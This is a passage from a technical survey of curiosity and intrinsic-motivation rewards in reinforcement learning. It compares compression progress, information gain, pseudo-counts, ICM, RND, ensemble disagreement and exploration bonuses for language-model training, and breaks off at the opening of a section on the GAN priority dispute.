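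The ratio of proof length to statement length succeeded 67% to 69% of the time, and the number of layers beneath a theorem succeeded 71% to 73% of the time. A weighted combination of many features of the statement and proof was better, at 78% to 83%. Measures of later use succeeded only 58% to 63% of the time and did not improve the combination, which counts against Bengio and Malkin's substitute. For definitions, though, later use was the better guide.

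So features related to compression are some guide to what mathematicians value, but none of them is enough alone. Gangloff points out that a short statement can have a long proof because of a routine calculation, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), by Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, uses a language model to write programs that rate mathematical concepts, rather than choosing a formula in advance. The method keeps improving the programs that help an agent discover more concepts. The resulting programs beat hand-written measures in elementary number theory and finite fields.

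None of this tests Schmidhuber's own definition of interestingness, because the ratio of proof to statement does not change with the reader's expertise or with repeated reading.

### A score for the object or for the encounter

Schmidhuber denies that aesthetics has an objective ideal ratio between the expected and the unexpected, and he groups George David Birkhoff and Max Bense with the theorists who looked for one. In 1933, Birkhoff, a mathematician, proposed scoring beauty as M = O/C, where O is an object's order and C its complexity. Bense, a philosopher, later recast the ratio in the terms of Shannon's information theory, with redundancy as order and entropy as complexity.

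A score that depends only on the object, like Birkhoff's, can't explain why a song gets boring or why training changes what people hear in it. Schmidhuber's measure can, because it depends on what the observer knows and how they learn. But anyone who accepts Birkhoff's rules for counting order and complexity can calculate his score from the object alone. Calculating Schmidhuber's would require the observer's compressor before and after the encounter, which nobody can observe in a person.

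### What could count against the theory

Schmidhuber deliberately leaves some pleasures out of the theory. A hot bath on a cold day may feel beautiful, and a song may bring back a first kiss, but he treats these as external rewards, like the praise and money that some artists want. Separating these motives is reasonable, since a person can love a song for more than one reason, but it also makes counterexamples easy to explain away. If someone plays the same song every day for years, a defender can attribute this to memories or to the status of having good taste. That reply is convincing only if there is independent evidence of the other motive. The formula also counts every saved bit equally, and Moshe Looks has objected that some data matters more than other data.

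For some jokes, one can identify the unnoticed regularity before anyone laughs. Schmidhuber's theory then predicts that a reader who doesn't know the missing F-word won't find the list funny, and that the joke won't be funny a second time. Anyone who thinks humor is surprise followed by an explanation would expect the same. Schmidhuber's theory differs by attaching a quantity to the effect, but his examples don't fit that quantity well. The joke saves a few bits and the law of gravity saves vastly more, yet people laugh at the joke. He could reply that interestingness is a rate, and that the joke saves its bits within a second. But noticing that a list of 100 different names is in alphabetical order saves about 525 bits at a glance, and it isn't funny. Compression progress might explain why a joke is rewarding, but something more is needed to explain why people laugh.

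If one can choose the observer's compressor after the fact, almost nothing counts against the theory. One can say that people who like a piece of music found a new pattern in it, and that for people who don't, the pattern was too familiar or too hard. The theory is much easier to refute if the compressor, or some measurable stand-in for it, is fixed beforehand. Then nobody should stay interested in pure noise, or in a pattern they have completely mastered, unless they have some other motive, and interest should be greatest when predictions are improving fastest. Schmidhuber proposed testing this by giving people sequences of events with hidden patterns and asking them to rate how rewarding it feels as their predictions improve.

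## The case for information gain

Compression progress measures how much learning shortens an agent's compressed record of its past. Under the main Bayesian alternative, information gain, an observation is valuable to the extent that it changes the agent's beliefs about the world.

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and gives each hypothesis θ a probability w(θ). When it observes x, Bayes' rule turns these into new probabilities w(θ|x). The information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones:

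IG(x) = Σ w(θ|x) log₂ [w(θ|x) / w(θ)]

The sum runs over all hypotheses and becomes an integral if they form a continuum. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, and the agent learns that it is in one of the top four. Each of those four hypotheses doubles in probability, so the gain is one bit. An observation that is equally probable under every hypothesis leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the gain is zero even if the observation was improbable. An agent that already knows a screen shows pure static therefore gains nothing by watching it.

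The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging experiments by information gain in 1956. According to *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011), the agent that Schmidhuber built with Jan Storck and Sepp Hochreiter in 1995 combined this measure with reinforcement learning. Other researchers later renamed the measure Bayesian surprise and linked it to where people look.

### Three measures of a coin toss

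Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. It tosses the coin once and gets heads. Its belief, which was flat, now has density 2θ at bias θ, and the information gain is

∫₀¹ 2θ log₂(2θ) dθ = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.28 bits

Prediction gain is a version of Schmidhuber's reward that takes less computation. It measures the bits saved on the latest observation alone. The agent assigned heads a probability of 1/2 before the toss and 2/3 afterwards, so the prediction gain is log₂(2/3) − log₂(1/2), or about 0.42 bits. Compression progress is also about 0.42 bits, because the old compressor needs 1 bit to store this one-toss history and the new one needs 0.58.

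*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) proves an identity that accounts for the missing 0.14 bits. If the hypotheses themselves don't change with experience, prediction gain equals information gain plus a second divergence, between the agent's beliefs after an observation and those it would hold after seeing the same thing again. In this example, the second divergence is 0.14 bits because a second head would still change the agent's beliefs.

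The measures diverge on longer histories. The table below compares them for the same agent, treating each saved compressor as a fixed prediction for every toss. After h heads in n tosses, the predicted probability of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

| History | Information gain from the starting beliefs | Bits saved by one update at the end | Total bits saved by updating after every toss |
|---|---|---|---|
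| 1 toss, heads | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 tosses, 500 heads | 3.9 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 tosses, 900 heads | 4.7 | 531 | 5.4 |

Information gain reflects how precisely the agent has estimated the coin's bias. The number of bits saved depends on how much data the bias explains and how wrong the old compressor was. With 500 heads, a single update at the end saves no bits, because the agent was already predicting even odds. But the agent has still learned that the coin is close to fair, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to bet on it.

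The last column shows that compression progress also depends heavily on when the compressor updates. If it learns after every toss, it soon predicts the biased coin well, so it wastes few bits and has few to recover. If it waits until the end, it recovers 531 bits, though it ends up with the same knowledge. Information gain, measured from the starting beliefs, does not depend on when the compressor updates.

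The measures can differ in sign. Suppose the first eight tosses land heads and the ninth lands tails. For the ninth toss, information gain is 0.54 bits and prediction gain is 0.86 bits, but compression progress is −0.24 bits. Compression progress is negative because the old prediction of 90% heads fits the nine tosses better than the new one of 82%, which the agent's prior still pulls toward 50%. An agent rewarded for compression progress would therefore be penalized for a sensible update.

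### From beliefs to counts

Information gain is hard to compute for a complicated model, so Bellemare and colleagues looked for something simpler that could stand in for it. In a small world, an agent can count how often it has visited each state. In a large one it rarely sees exactly the same state twice, and they therefore define a pseudo-count from the model's predictions. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives to x before observing it, and ρ′ the probability it gives to x afterwards. The pseudo-count N̂ and the pseudo-total n̂ are the numbers that satisfy

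ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

For the coin, ρ is 1/2 and ρ′ is 2/3, which gives N̂ = 1 and n̂ = 2. The agent predicts as if it had started with one head in two tosses.

Bellemare and colleagues then prove that

IG ≤ PG ≤ 1/N̂ and PG ≤ 1/√N̂

where PG is prediction gain and all the logarithms are natural ones. In these units the coin's information gain is 0.19 and its prediction gain 0.29, both well under the bound of 1. The theorem holds for a weighted mixture of models in which no model ever lowers the probability of an observation after seeing it. A neural network that one training step can make worse has no such guarantee, and its prediction gain can be negative. The theorem also concerns models of how often states occur, and these ignore which state follows which.

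When an agent can count visits, the inequality limits immediate information gain to a constant divided by the visit count N. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that no bonus this small, added to extrinsic reward, can guarantee near-optimal behavior within a reasonable number of steps. After 100 visits, 1/N is 0.01 while 1/√N is still 0.1, so an agent with a 1/√N bonus keeps returning for longer. Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of roughly this form in their Atari experiments. Their objection to information gain applies to rewarding the gain from the next observation, and they note that an agent that maximizes the sum of its future gains can still behave optimally.

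### What compression counts

Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that information gain usually ignores the length of the model's own description. This matters most for facts that are fixed but have no pattern, such as the contents of a book of a million random binary digits. A Bayesian agent that doesn't know the digits gains one bit from each digit it reads, so if it seeks information gain it will read the whole book. A compressor that counts its own size saves nothing on a first reading, since it has to store every digit either in its model or in its data, so Schmidhuber's agent would stop reading.

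It isn't obvious which of them is right. The digits are worth knowing if the book is a list of safe combinations, but if it is one of a billion books of digits, an agent that reads them all will never do anything else. This is different from the noisy-TV problem, because the digits stay the same and the agent does learn them.

Compression also covers discoveries that an agent makes by thinking. Under Bayes' formula, beliefs change only when an observation arrives, and the theory assumes that the agent has already worked out what each hypothesis predicts. A real learner may recognize stored digits of π only after staring at them for a week, and its code then gets much shorter although it has observed nothing new. What an agent can learn also depends on its hypotheses. The 1995 agent could not have recognized the digits. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include every program would find π quickly,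 but no computer can carry out its calculations. In a simpler example from Sun and colleagues, an agent whose predictions depend only on the sign of an unknown number can learn nothing about the number except its sign.

### Knowing the value of an observation beforehand

An advantage of the Bayesian approach over compression progress is that the agent can calculate the expected information gain of an action before taking it. For each possible observation, it works out how its beliefs would change and weights the resulting gain by the observation's probability. The total equals the mutual information between the unknown hypothesis and the coming observation. One toss of the unknown coin has an expected gain of 0.28 bits, compared with zero for a coin known to be fair. Schmidhuber's controller has to estimate the value of an action from past rewards for similar actions.

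Prior uncertainty also limits the total information an agent can expect to gain. On average, information gain equals the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, and that entropy can't fall below zero if the hypotheses are countable. An agent looking for a key in one of eight drawers can expect to gain at most three bits, however long it searches. The equality can fail for a single observation. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one of two hypotheses and new evidence leaves it at 50%. Its entropy rises by 0.53 bits, but its information gain, measured as a divergence, is 0.74 bits.

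*Entropic Regret I Deterministic MDPs* uses the limit on information gain to derive a guarantee about reward, with a technique that goes back to Russo and Van Roy. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, acts for an episode as though that hypothesis were true, and then updates its beliefs. Any reward it expects to lose through ignorance during the episode implies some minimum gain in information. Because the agent can gain only a limited amount of information, its total expected loss is limited too.

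The unknown coin has no such limit, because its bias can take infinitely many values. Sun and colleagues show that the expected total gain grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses. To learn one more bit, the agent needs roughly four times as many tosses in total. It can always learn more, but it learns less and less from each toss.

### Planning to learn

To let an agent plan for what it will learn later, Sun and colleagues define a curiosity value for each action:

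q_τ(h, a) = g(a|h) + E[max over a′ of q_{τ−1}(h′, a′)]

Here h is the history, g(a|h) is the expected gain from the next observation, τ is the number of actions left, and h′ is the history after that observation. They prove that an agent that always takes the highest-value action collects the most information possible, on average, over its lifetime.

Information gains add up only in expectation, so the formula is not quite ordinary reinforcement learning with information gain as the reward. With the unknown coin, a first head brings 0.28 bits and a tail after it brings 0.38, or 0.66 in total. Yet the beliefs after both tosses are only 0.18 bits from where they started, because the tail partly undid the effect of the head. Adding up past gains can therefore exaggerate how much the agent has learned.

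Exact planning takes a lot of computation. With two actions and four possible observations per step, looking 20 steps ahead means considering about 10¹⁸ possible futures. Sun and colleagues propose an approximation in which the agent treats its current model as correct, computes the best plan for it by dynamic programming, takes one step, updates the model and plans again. They prove that this becomes as good as exact planning in the long run, provided that the world has finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other.

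The planning agent was tested in a world of 60 states, with two clusters of five joined by a corridor of 50. Movement within a cluster was random in ways the agent had to learn, while movement along the corridor was completely predictable. In a typical run of 4,000 steps, an agent that moved at random had trouble getting through the corridor. A standard reinforcement learner rewarded with the information gain from each observation never left its first cluster, because it found after a few steps that the corridor taught it nothing and did not look past it to the second cluster. The planning agent traveled back and forth between the clusters and learned the most, especially early on. An agent that always took the action with the largest expected gain also crossed the corridor but learned more slowly.

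For a neural network, each hypothesis is a setting of perhaps millions of weights, so exact Bayesian updating is infeasible. VIME, which Rein Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, keeps an approximate probability distribution over the weights of a network that predicts what the agent will observe. The agent's reward is how far each new observation moves that distribution. Bellemare and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to an approximation of prediction gain, so even the best-known neural version of information gain is close to Schmidhuber's measure.

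Later systems moved away from distributions over weights. Herrmann and Schmidhuber cite work from 2020 and 2025 that measures information gain over latent variables, the internal quantities a model uses to summarize what it observes. Another 2025 method measures how much an observation changes the model's predictions about data it already has. This is close to the compression rule, since both measure how new learning changes the way the model handles old data.

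### Agents that seek only knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau studied a universal agent whose only goal is knowledge. He replaced the extrinsic reward in Hutter's AIXI with the goal of exploring the world completely. Such an agent never has to trade exploration against exploitation, as Jan Leike notes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

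These agents predict by averaging over all the environments they consider possible:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

where ν(e) is the probability that environment ν gives to the observation e, and w(ν) is the agent's current belief in ν. In the universal version, the initial belief in an environment is 2^−K, where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. If the agent ever becomes certain which environment it is in, its total information gain is −log₂ 2^−K, or K bits. It has gained exactly as many bits as the shortest description of its world contains. By contrast, a compressor that counts its own size has to pay for those K bits before it makes any net saving.

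Orseau's early agents were entropy-seeking, meaning they looked for observations with low probability under ξ. The Shannon version scores an observation at −log ξ, and the Square version at −ξ. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced both scores with information gain and named the resulting agent KL-KSA, for Kullback-Leibler knowledge-seeking agent.

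The uncertainty that makes an observation improbable under ξ can be epistemic or aleatoric. The expected surprise of an observation is the expected information gain plus the average randomness of the environments, and the entropy-seeking agent maximizes the sum. In a variant of Young's two rooms, the agent can either roll a die that it knows to be fair or go and look at the lamp. Each roll gives log₂ 6, or 2.58, bits of surprise, while looking at the lamp gives 1 bit once. The entropy-seeking agent therefore rolls the die forever, whereas KL-KSA goes to look at the lamp because it expects no information gain from the die. If every environment is deterministic, the random part disappears and both kinds of agent maximize the same quantity.

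Even then, the entropy-seeking agent can choose a less informative action unless its probabilities are corrected. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, consider environments that may stop without producing an observation. One action distinguishes two environments but produces an observation only 10% of the time. Another produces the same observation in both environments 50% of the time. Without the correction, the agent scores the first action at 0.43 and the second at 0.5, so it picks the second, which can't show which environment it is in.

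### What the theorems guarantee

For deterministic computable environments, Leike and Hutter report that both kinds of agent are strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning the value of their actions converges to the best possible value. In random environments, Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. AIXI lacks this property. It learns the consequences of its own actions, but may never discover what other actions would have led to. KL-KSA also avoids inescapable traps, though only because a trap would end its learning.

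Tor Lattimore used information gain to repair AIXI. His agent BayesExp follows an information-seeking policy for a while whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time. Otherwise it pursues reward. If the agent discounts future rewards at a fixed rate, its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every computable environment, including random ones. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) discusses a later agent, Inq, for which the shortfall itself goes to zero, not just its average.

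These results all concern the limit of infinite time and give no useful estimate of how long an agent needs. The universal agents also cannot be run exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate near-optimal knowledge-seeking with a finite planning horizon. The program's successive answers eventually settle on the right one, but it does not indicate when they have.

### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

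Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built small versions of these agents and tested them in mazes on a 10 × 10 grid. At each step, an agent could sense only whether each of the four neighboring squares was a wall. One square held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. The agents planned six steps ahead, simulating 600 futures per decision. The scores are averages over 50 runs.

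In one test, the maze included a square that produced random observations from a large set. The Shannon and Square agents fixated on it and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA explored normally. In a plot from *AIXIJS*, the thesis behind the project (Aslanides, 2016), one entropy-seeking agent's curve hides the other's because both made equally little progress.

Without the noisy square, the outcome depended on what the agents already knew. In one version, they knew the layout and were uncertain only about which of the 100 squares held the dispenser. That uncertainty was at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and finding the dispenser removed all of it. After that, the only thing they couldn't predict was whether the dispenser would give a reward, so the entropy-seeking agents stayed beside it. KL-KSA had nothing left to learn and wandered at random, which made it a slightly better explorer.

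In the other version, the agents also had to learn the layout. Even a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of square has about 70 billion layouts, too many to enumerate, so Aslanides and colleagues had the agents hold a separate belief about each square. Here KL-KSA explored considerably more than the other two. In one illustrated run, it had found the dispenser by step 36, left it alone, and discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. It was still gaining a little information from squares it had already visited, as the coin-tosser does from its thousandth toss. Agents modeled on AIXI, which were designed to maximize payouts, had effectively stopped exploring by about step 150.

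The experiments confirm the theory's prediction about noise for agents that could do nearly exact Bayesian updating. Aslanides and colleagues told these agents which features of the maze were unknown and which were random, so the experiments do not test whether an agent that learns its own model from pixels can separate uncertainty from noise as cleanly.

KL-KSA's indifference to the dispenser is harmless in an agent whose only goal is knowledge, but it is a drawback when exploration is meant to serve another goal. KL-KSA values a square that cannot affect its reward as much as any other square with the same uncertainty. In *Exploration Potential*, Leike (2016) proposes a measure that takes rewards into account and counts only exploration that bears on how to act. He proves that an agent learns to act optimally in every environment it considers possible if and only if this measure goes to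 zero.

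## The case for prediction error and novelty

Most researchers who trained agents on the pixels of video games settled for signals that take less computation than information gain or compression progress. One is novelty, which is high when the agent has seen few things like the current observation. Another is prediction error. Both usually fall with experience, so they can steer an agent toward things it has yet to learn. Neither requires comparing an old model with a new one.

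The argument for prediction error and novelty is mainly practical. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) mention learning progress as a proposed method for keeping agents from being drawn to noise, but they knew of no feasible way to measure it. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) also found that such measures take too much computation to use at scale. Herrmann and Schmidhuber concede in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that finding out how much an agent learns from one task can take a full training phase.

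### Counting on a screen

The simplest novelty bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state. For game screens, Bellemare and colleagues replaced N with their pseudo-count. Solving the two equations that define it gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once raises its probability under the model from 0.001 to 0.0011, its pseudo-count N̂ is about 10. Their bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.016 for the screen in this example.

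In Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, the pseudo-count was close to zero when the chicken first reached the far side, and afterwards it rose roughly in line with the number of crossings. The cars were in different places each time, so the model had to treat different screens as similar.

The main test was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and rewards can be hundreds of actions apart. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points.

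*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) extends the method to neural networks. It also covers hashing, a cruder version that gives similar observations the same code and counts how often each code occurs. Both versions require someone to decide which observations are similar. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that when there are more possible observations than an agent could ever see, novelty depends entirely on that decision.

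### Predicting what the agent can affect

An agent that tries to predict every pixel may never lose interest in leaves moving in the wind. To avoid this, Pathak and colleagues built the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which computes its reward in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the current screen and the next one into two lists of numbers, or features.
2. An inverse model guesses from both lists which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder, so the features retain whatever helps to identify the action.
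3. A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action.
4. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, times a constant.

The leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does, so training gives the encoder no reason to represent them.

The first test was a nine-room maze from the game Doom, with a single reward for finding a vest. From a starting point 270 steps away, a standard learner never found the vest, while the ICM agent learned to find it every time, even when white noise covered 40% of its view. An agent that predicted raw pixels also learned the task, but struggled with the noise. From 350 steps away, only the ICM agent succeeded, in about two-thirds of runs. VIME, the neural version of information gain, averaged 46% from the nearer starting point, but it used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the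 difference isn't entirely due to the intrinsic reward.

Pathak and colleagues also had an agent play Super Mario Bros. with no reward except curiosity. It got through more than 30% of the first level, then kept dying at a pit that takes 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross. They moved the trained agent to the third level, where it covered an average distance of 319. Further training on curiosity alone reduced this to 97. The agent had reached a point it couldn't pass, and everything before that point had become predictable, so it had almost no reward left and its behavior deteriorated.

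In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the same kind of reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They withheld the score and the end-of-game signal, because an agent can do well at some games just by trying to stay alive. Agents with ICM features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents whose encoder had fixed random weights did so in 70%. In a two-player version of Pong where curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually got so long that the game software malfunctioned.

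Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity leads to high scores because designers make games that reward players for reaching new things. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks produces less familiar patterns, and losing the last life brings back the familiar starting wall. The scores therefore partly reflect how the games were designed. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play.

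### A question with a fixed answer

A prediction can be wrong because the model has seen too little data, because the outcome is random, because the model lacks the necessary information or capacity, or because training failed to find the best model. Only the first cause indicates novelty. Random Network Distillation (RND) removes the second and third by changing what the agent has to predict.

RND starts with a target network whose random weights never change. The target turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, receives the same screen and learns to output the same numbers. The reward is the predictor's squared error. The numbers are arbitrary, but the predictor has been trained on familiar screens and so makes smaller errors on them. The target is deterministic, so it always produces the same numbers for the same screen.

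In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly on every possible screen, and the reward would vanish even for new screens. To test this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell only as the number of examples grew, so it had not learned to copy the target on every image.

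They then compared RND with an agent that had no bonus and one that predicted features of the next screen, keeping the rest of the method the same. Most runs lasted about 2 billion frames. The table gives average final scores.

| Reward added to the game score | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 | −3 |
| None | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
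| Error in predicting the next screen | 400 | 33 | 1,712 | 0 |
| Average human, for comparison | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 | 6,464 |

RND was the first method to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One longer run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen did worse than the agent with no bonus. Burda and colleagues had set the games to repeat the previous action at random from time to time, so the agent could not predict whether one more step at the boundary between two rooms would take it across. It ended up moving back and forth between the rooms, an unintended case of the noisy-TV problem.

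RND had trouble with long-term plans. The first level has six doors and only four keys, and each key opens one door. To finish the level, a player has to leave two easy doors shut and save keys for the last room, which the RND agent rarely did. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues think this may be because it had rarely reached such dangerous positions before.

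Later systems surpassed these scores. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set, using RND as one part of its novelty bonus. The 2021 version of Go-Explore averaged more than 40,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge by storing promising states, returning to them and exploring from there. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) keeps RND's two networks but trains the target network as well as the predictor.

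### The television in the maze

Schmidhuber's main objection to prediction error is that noise produces it forever. Burda and colleagues tested this in the large-scale study, in another nine-room maze with a single reward at the far end. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but typically learned to reach it every time with curiosity. They then put a television on a wall and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

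ICM had handled white noise, but it failed here because the agent's own actions changed the picture. A new picture is good evidence that the agent has just switched channels, so training the inverse model pushes the encoder to represent the picture. The forward model then has to predict a picture chosen at random.

Visit counts can avoid the trap in a small world. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites evidence that they do so reliably in simple grid mazes. If the television has 30 pictures, the agent soon sees each of them many times, and the bonus falls. But if every picture is new, each has an exact count of zero when it appears, so the bonus never falls. RND has a similar weakness because an endless supply of unfamiliar pictures can keep the predictor's errors high, even though the target's output for each picture is fixed.

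The 2021 paper proposes another solution, called AMA, in which the network estimates how much of its own error is noise and subtracts that from the reward. Until the estimate is good, noise can still attract the agent.

### Rewarding disagreement

In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) use five models instead of one. Each starts with different weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. All five predict the result of an action, and the reward is the variance of their predictions.

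Suppose five models estimate the chance that a coin lands heads, and their first estimates are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.04. After enough tosses of a fair coin, all five estimates will be close to 0.5 and their variance close to zero. The squared error of each prediction will stay near 0.25, because every toss comes up either heads (1) or tails (0). An agent rewarded for prediction error will therefore keep tossing the coin after an agent rewarded for disagreement among the models has stopped.

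In the maze with the television, the disagreement agent did better than an agent with a prediction-error reward. Without the television, the two did about equally well. The disagreement reward also doesn't depend on what happens next, so the agent can compute it before acting. This let Pathak and colleagues train a robot arm directly on the reward, without reinforcement learning. After 700 interactions, the robot touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random movements and 1% for a robot trained on prediction error with reinforcement learning. The two trained robots differed in both reward and training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much disagreement contributed by itself.

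Running several models takes more computation than running one. In the experiments of *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, ten times as many as the single forward model in ICM. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) reduces the extra computation by using small predictors inside a compact model of the world. Disagreement is also a rough estimate of how uncertain a Bayesian agent would be. So of the methods above, disagreement is both the best at dealing with the switchable television and the closest to information gain.

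### Against learning progress

Hou and colleagues compared these methods with a reward for learning progress. Their agent has a model that predicts the next observation and a second network that learns to estimate how large the model's errors were before its latest update. The reward is this estimate minus the model's error after the update, both on a logarithmic scale. For static, the two are equal on average, so the reward averages zero. The method needs only one additional network, which weakens the claim that measuring progress takes too much computation.

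One test used a simulated car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and measured how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could also freeze the car and see random numbers instead.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
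| Error in ICM features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Exploration fell least for learning progress when noise was available, as Schmidhuber would predict. But without noise, disagreement and ICM explored considerably more. Learning progress's lead over disagreement with noise is also uncertain, because each method had only five runs and the standard deviation for learning progress was 14.6 points.

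The pattern was similar in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. A method that rewards distance from earlier observations narrowly led when there was no noise. Learning progress did best when one wall showed static or when standing still brought up a random photograph. On Montezuma's Revenge, learning progress reached meaningful scores within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million. These runs were far shorter than the ones that made RND famous, so they measure early speed rather than final score.

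The results support rewarding an agent for improvement where noise is a serious problem. They are less direct evidence for compression progress, because the agent measured its errors on new observations and did not count the bits needed to store its whole history.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason, often rewarding only a correct final answer. A model trained this way may settle on a few ways of solving problems early in training and stop trying others.

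A curiosity bonus can encourage a model to keep exploring, but the older kinds are hard to apply to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes that the possible responses are far too numerous to count, and that ICM and RND need extra networks, which complicate training at this scale. It proposes computing a diversity bonus from the language model's own internal representations. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to count responses by hashing summaries of whole responses, but most received the same or neighboring codes, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

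Dai and colleagues instead reward responses that the model itself finds improbable. Their bonus B is the average of −log p over the words or word fragments in a response, where p is the probability that the model gave each one. A model could earn this bonus by writing nonsense, so they limit it in proportion to the ordinary reward r:

total reward = r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here ω sets the weight of the bonus, κ its upper limit and α its scale. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, ω is 1 and κ is 4. With the bonus, a correct answer can earn up to 1.25 and a wrong one at most −0.75. Confident mistakes get the heaviest penalty because they earn the smallest bonus. The bonus doesn't meet the definition in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, since it rewards surprise rather than improvement in a predictive model. In that respect it resembles Schmidhuber's 1990 design.

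Dai and colleagues tested the bonus on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, using four sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its average score from 9.2% to 48.2%, and adding the bonus raised it to 50.6%. On AIME, a competition exam with 15 questions, the gain of about 2.5 points is less than half a question.

The gain depended on phasing the bonus out. With the bonus at full strength throughout, the final average was 48.2%, the same as without it. Reducing it steadily gave 48.7%. Keeping it strong at first and then cutting it abruptly worked best. On the 2025 AIME, the model trained with the bonus improved more slowly at first but later overtook the model trained without it. The improvement outlasted the bonus within the training run, but Dai and colleagues did not test whether it lasts through further training or appears in larger models.

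Dai and colleagues also adapted the idea of disagreement. Some training methods use a critic, a network that estimates how much reward a partly written answer will earn. They gave the critic several outputs, trained each on different samples, and rewarded the model where the estimates diverged. With two outputs, the average rose from 46.5% to 46.6%. With four it reached 48.5%, and with sixteen, 48.6%.

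The point at which the bonus is added also matters. A common training method compares several answers to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the spread. If the rewards already include the bonus and every answer is wrong, they differ only in their bonuses. Dividing by the tiny spread can then make those differences count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) avoids this by adding its exploration bonus after the comparison.

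Dai and colleagues also found that the bonus for improbable responses kept the model's confidence better matched to its accuracy. Early in ordinary training, the model gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. With the bonus, the difference lasted throughout training.

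## Adversarial curiosity and the dispute over generative adversarial networks

A controller rewarded for the world model's prediction error gets more reward when the model predicts badly, so the two networks compete. Schmidhuber proposed such a contest in 1990. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and seven colleagues used a contest between two networks to generate images, and their generative adversarial network (GAN) became one of the best-known inventions in machine learning. Schmidhuber maintains that GANs are a special case of his artificial curiosity. The dispute mixes up three questions: who first published this kind of contest between networks, whether a GAN is an instance of the 1990 contest, and whether Goodfellow's work derived from Schmidhuber's.

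### A controller paid for the model's errors

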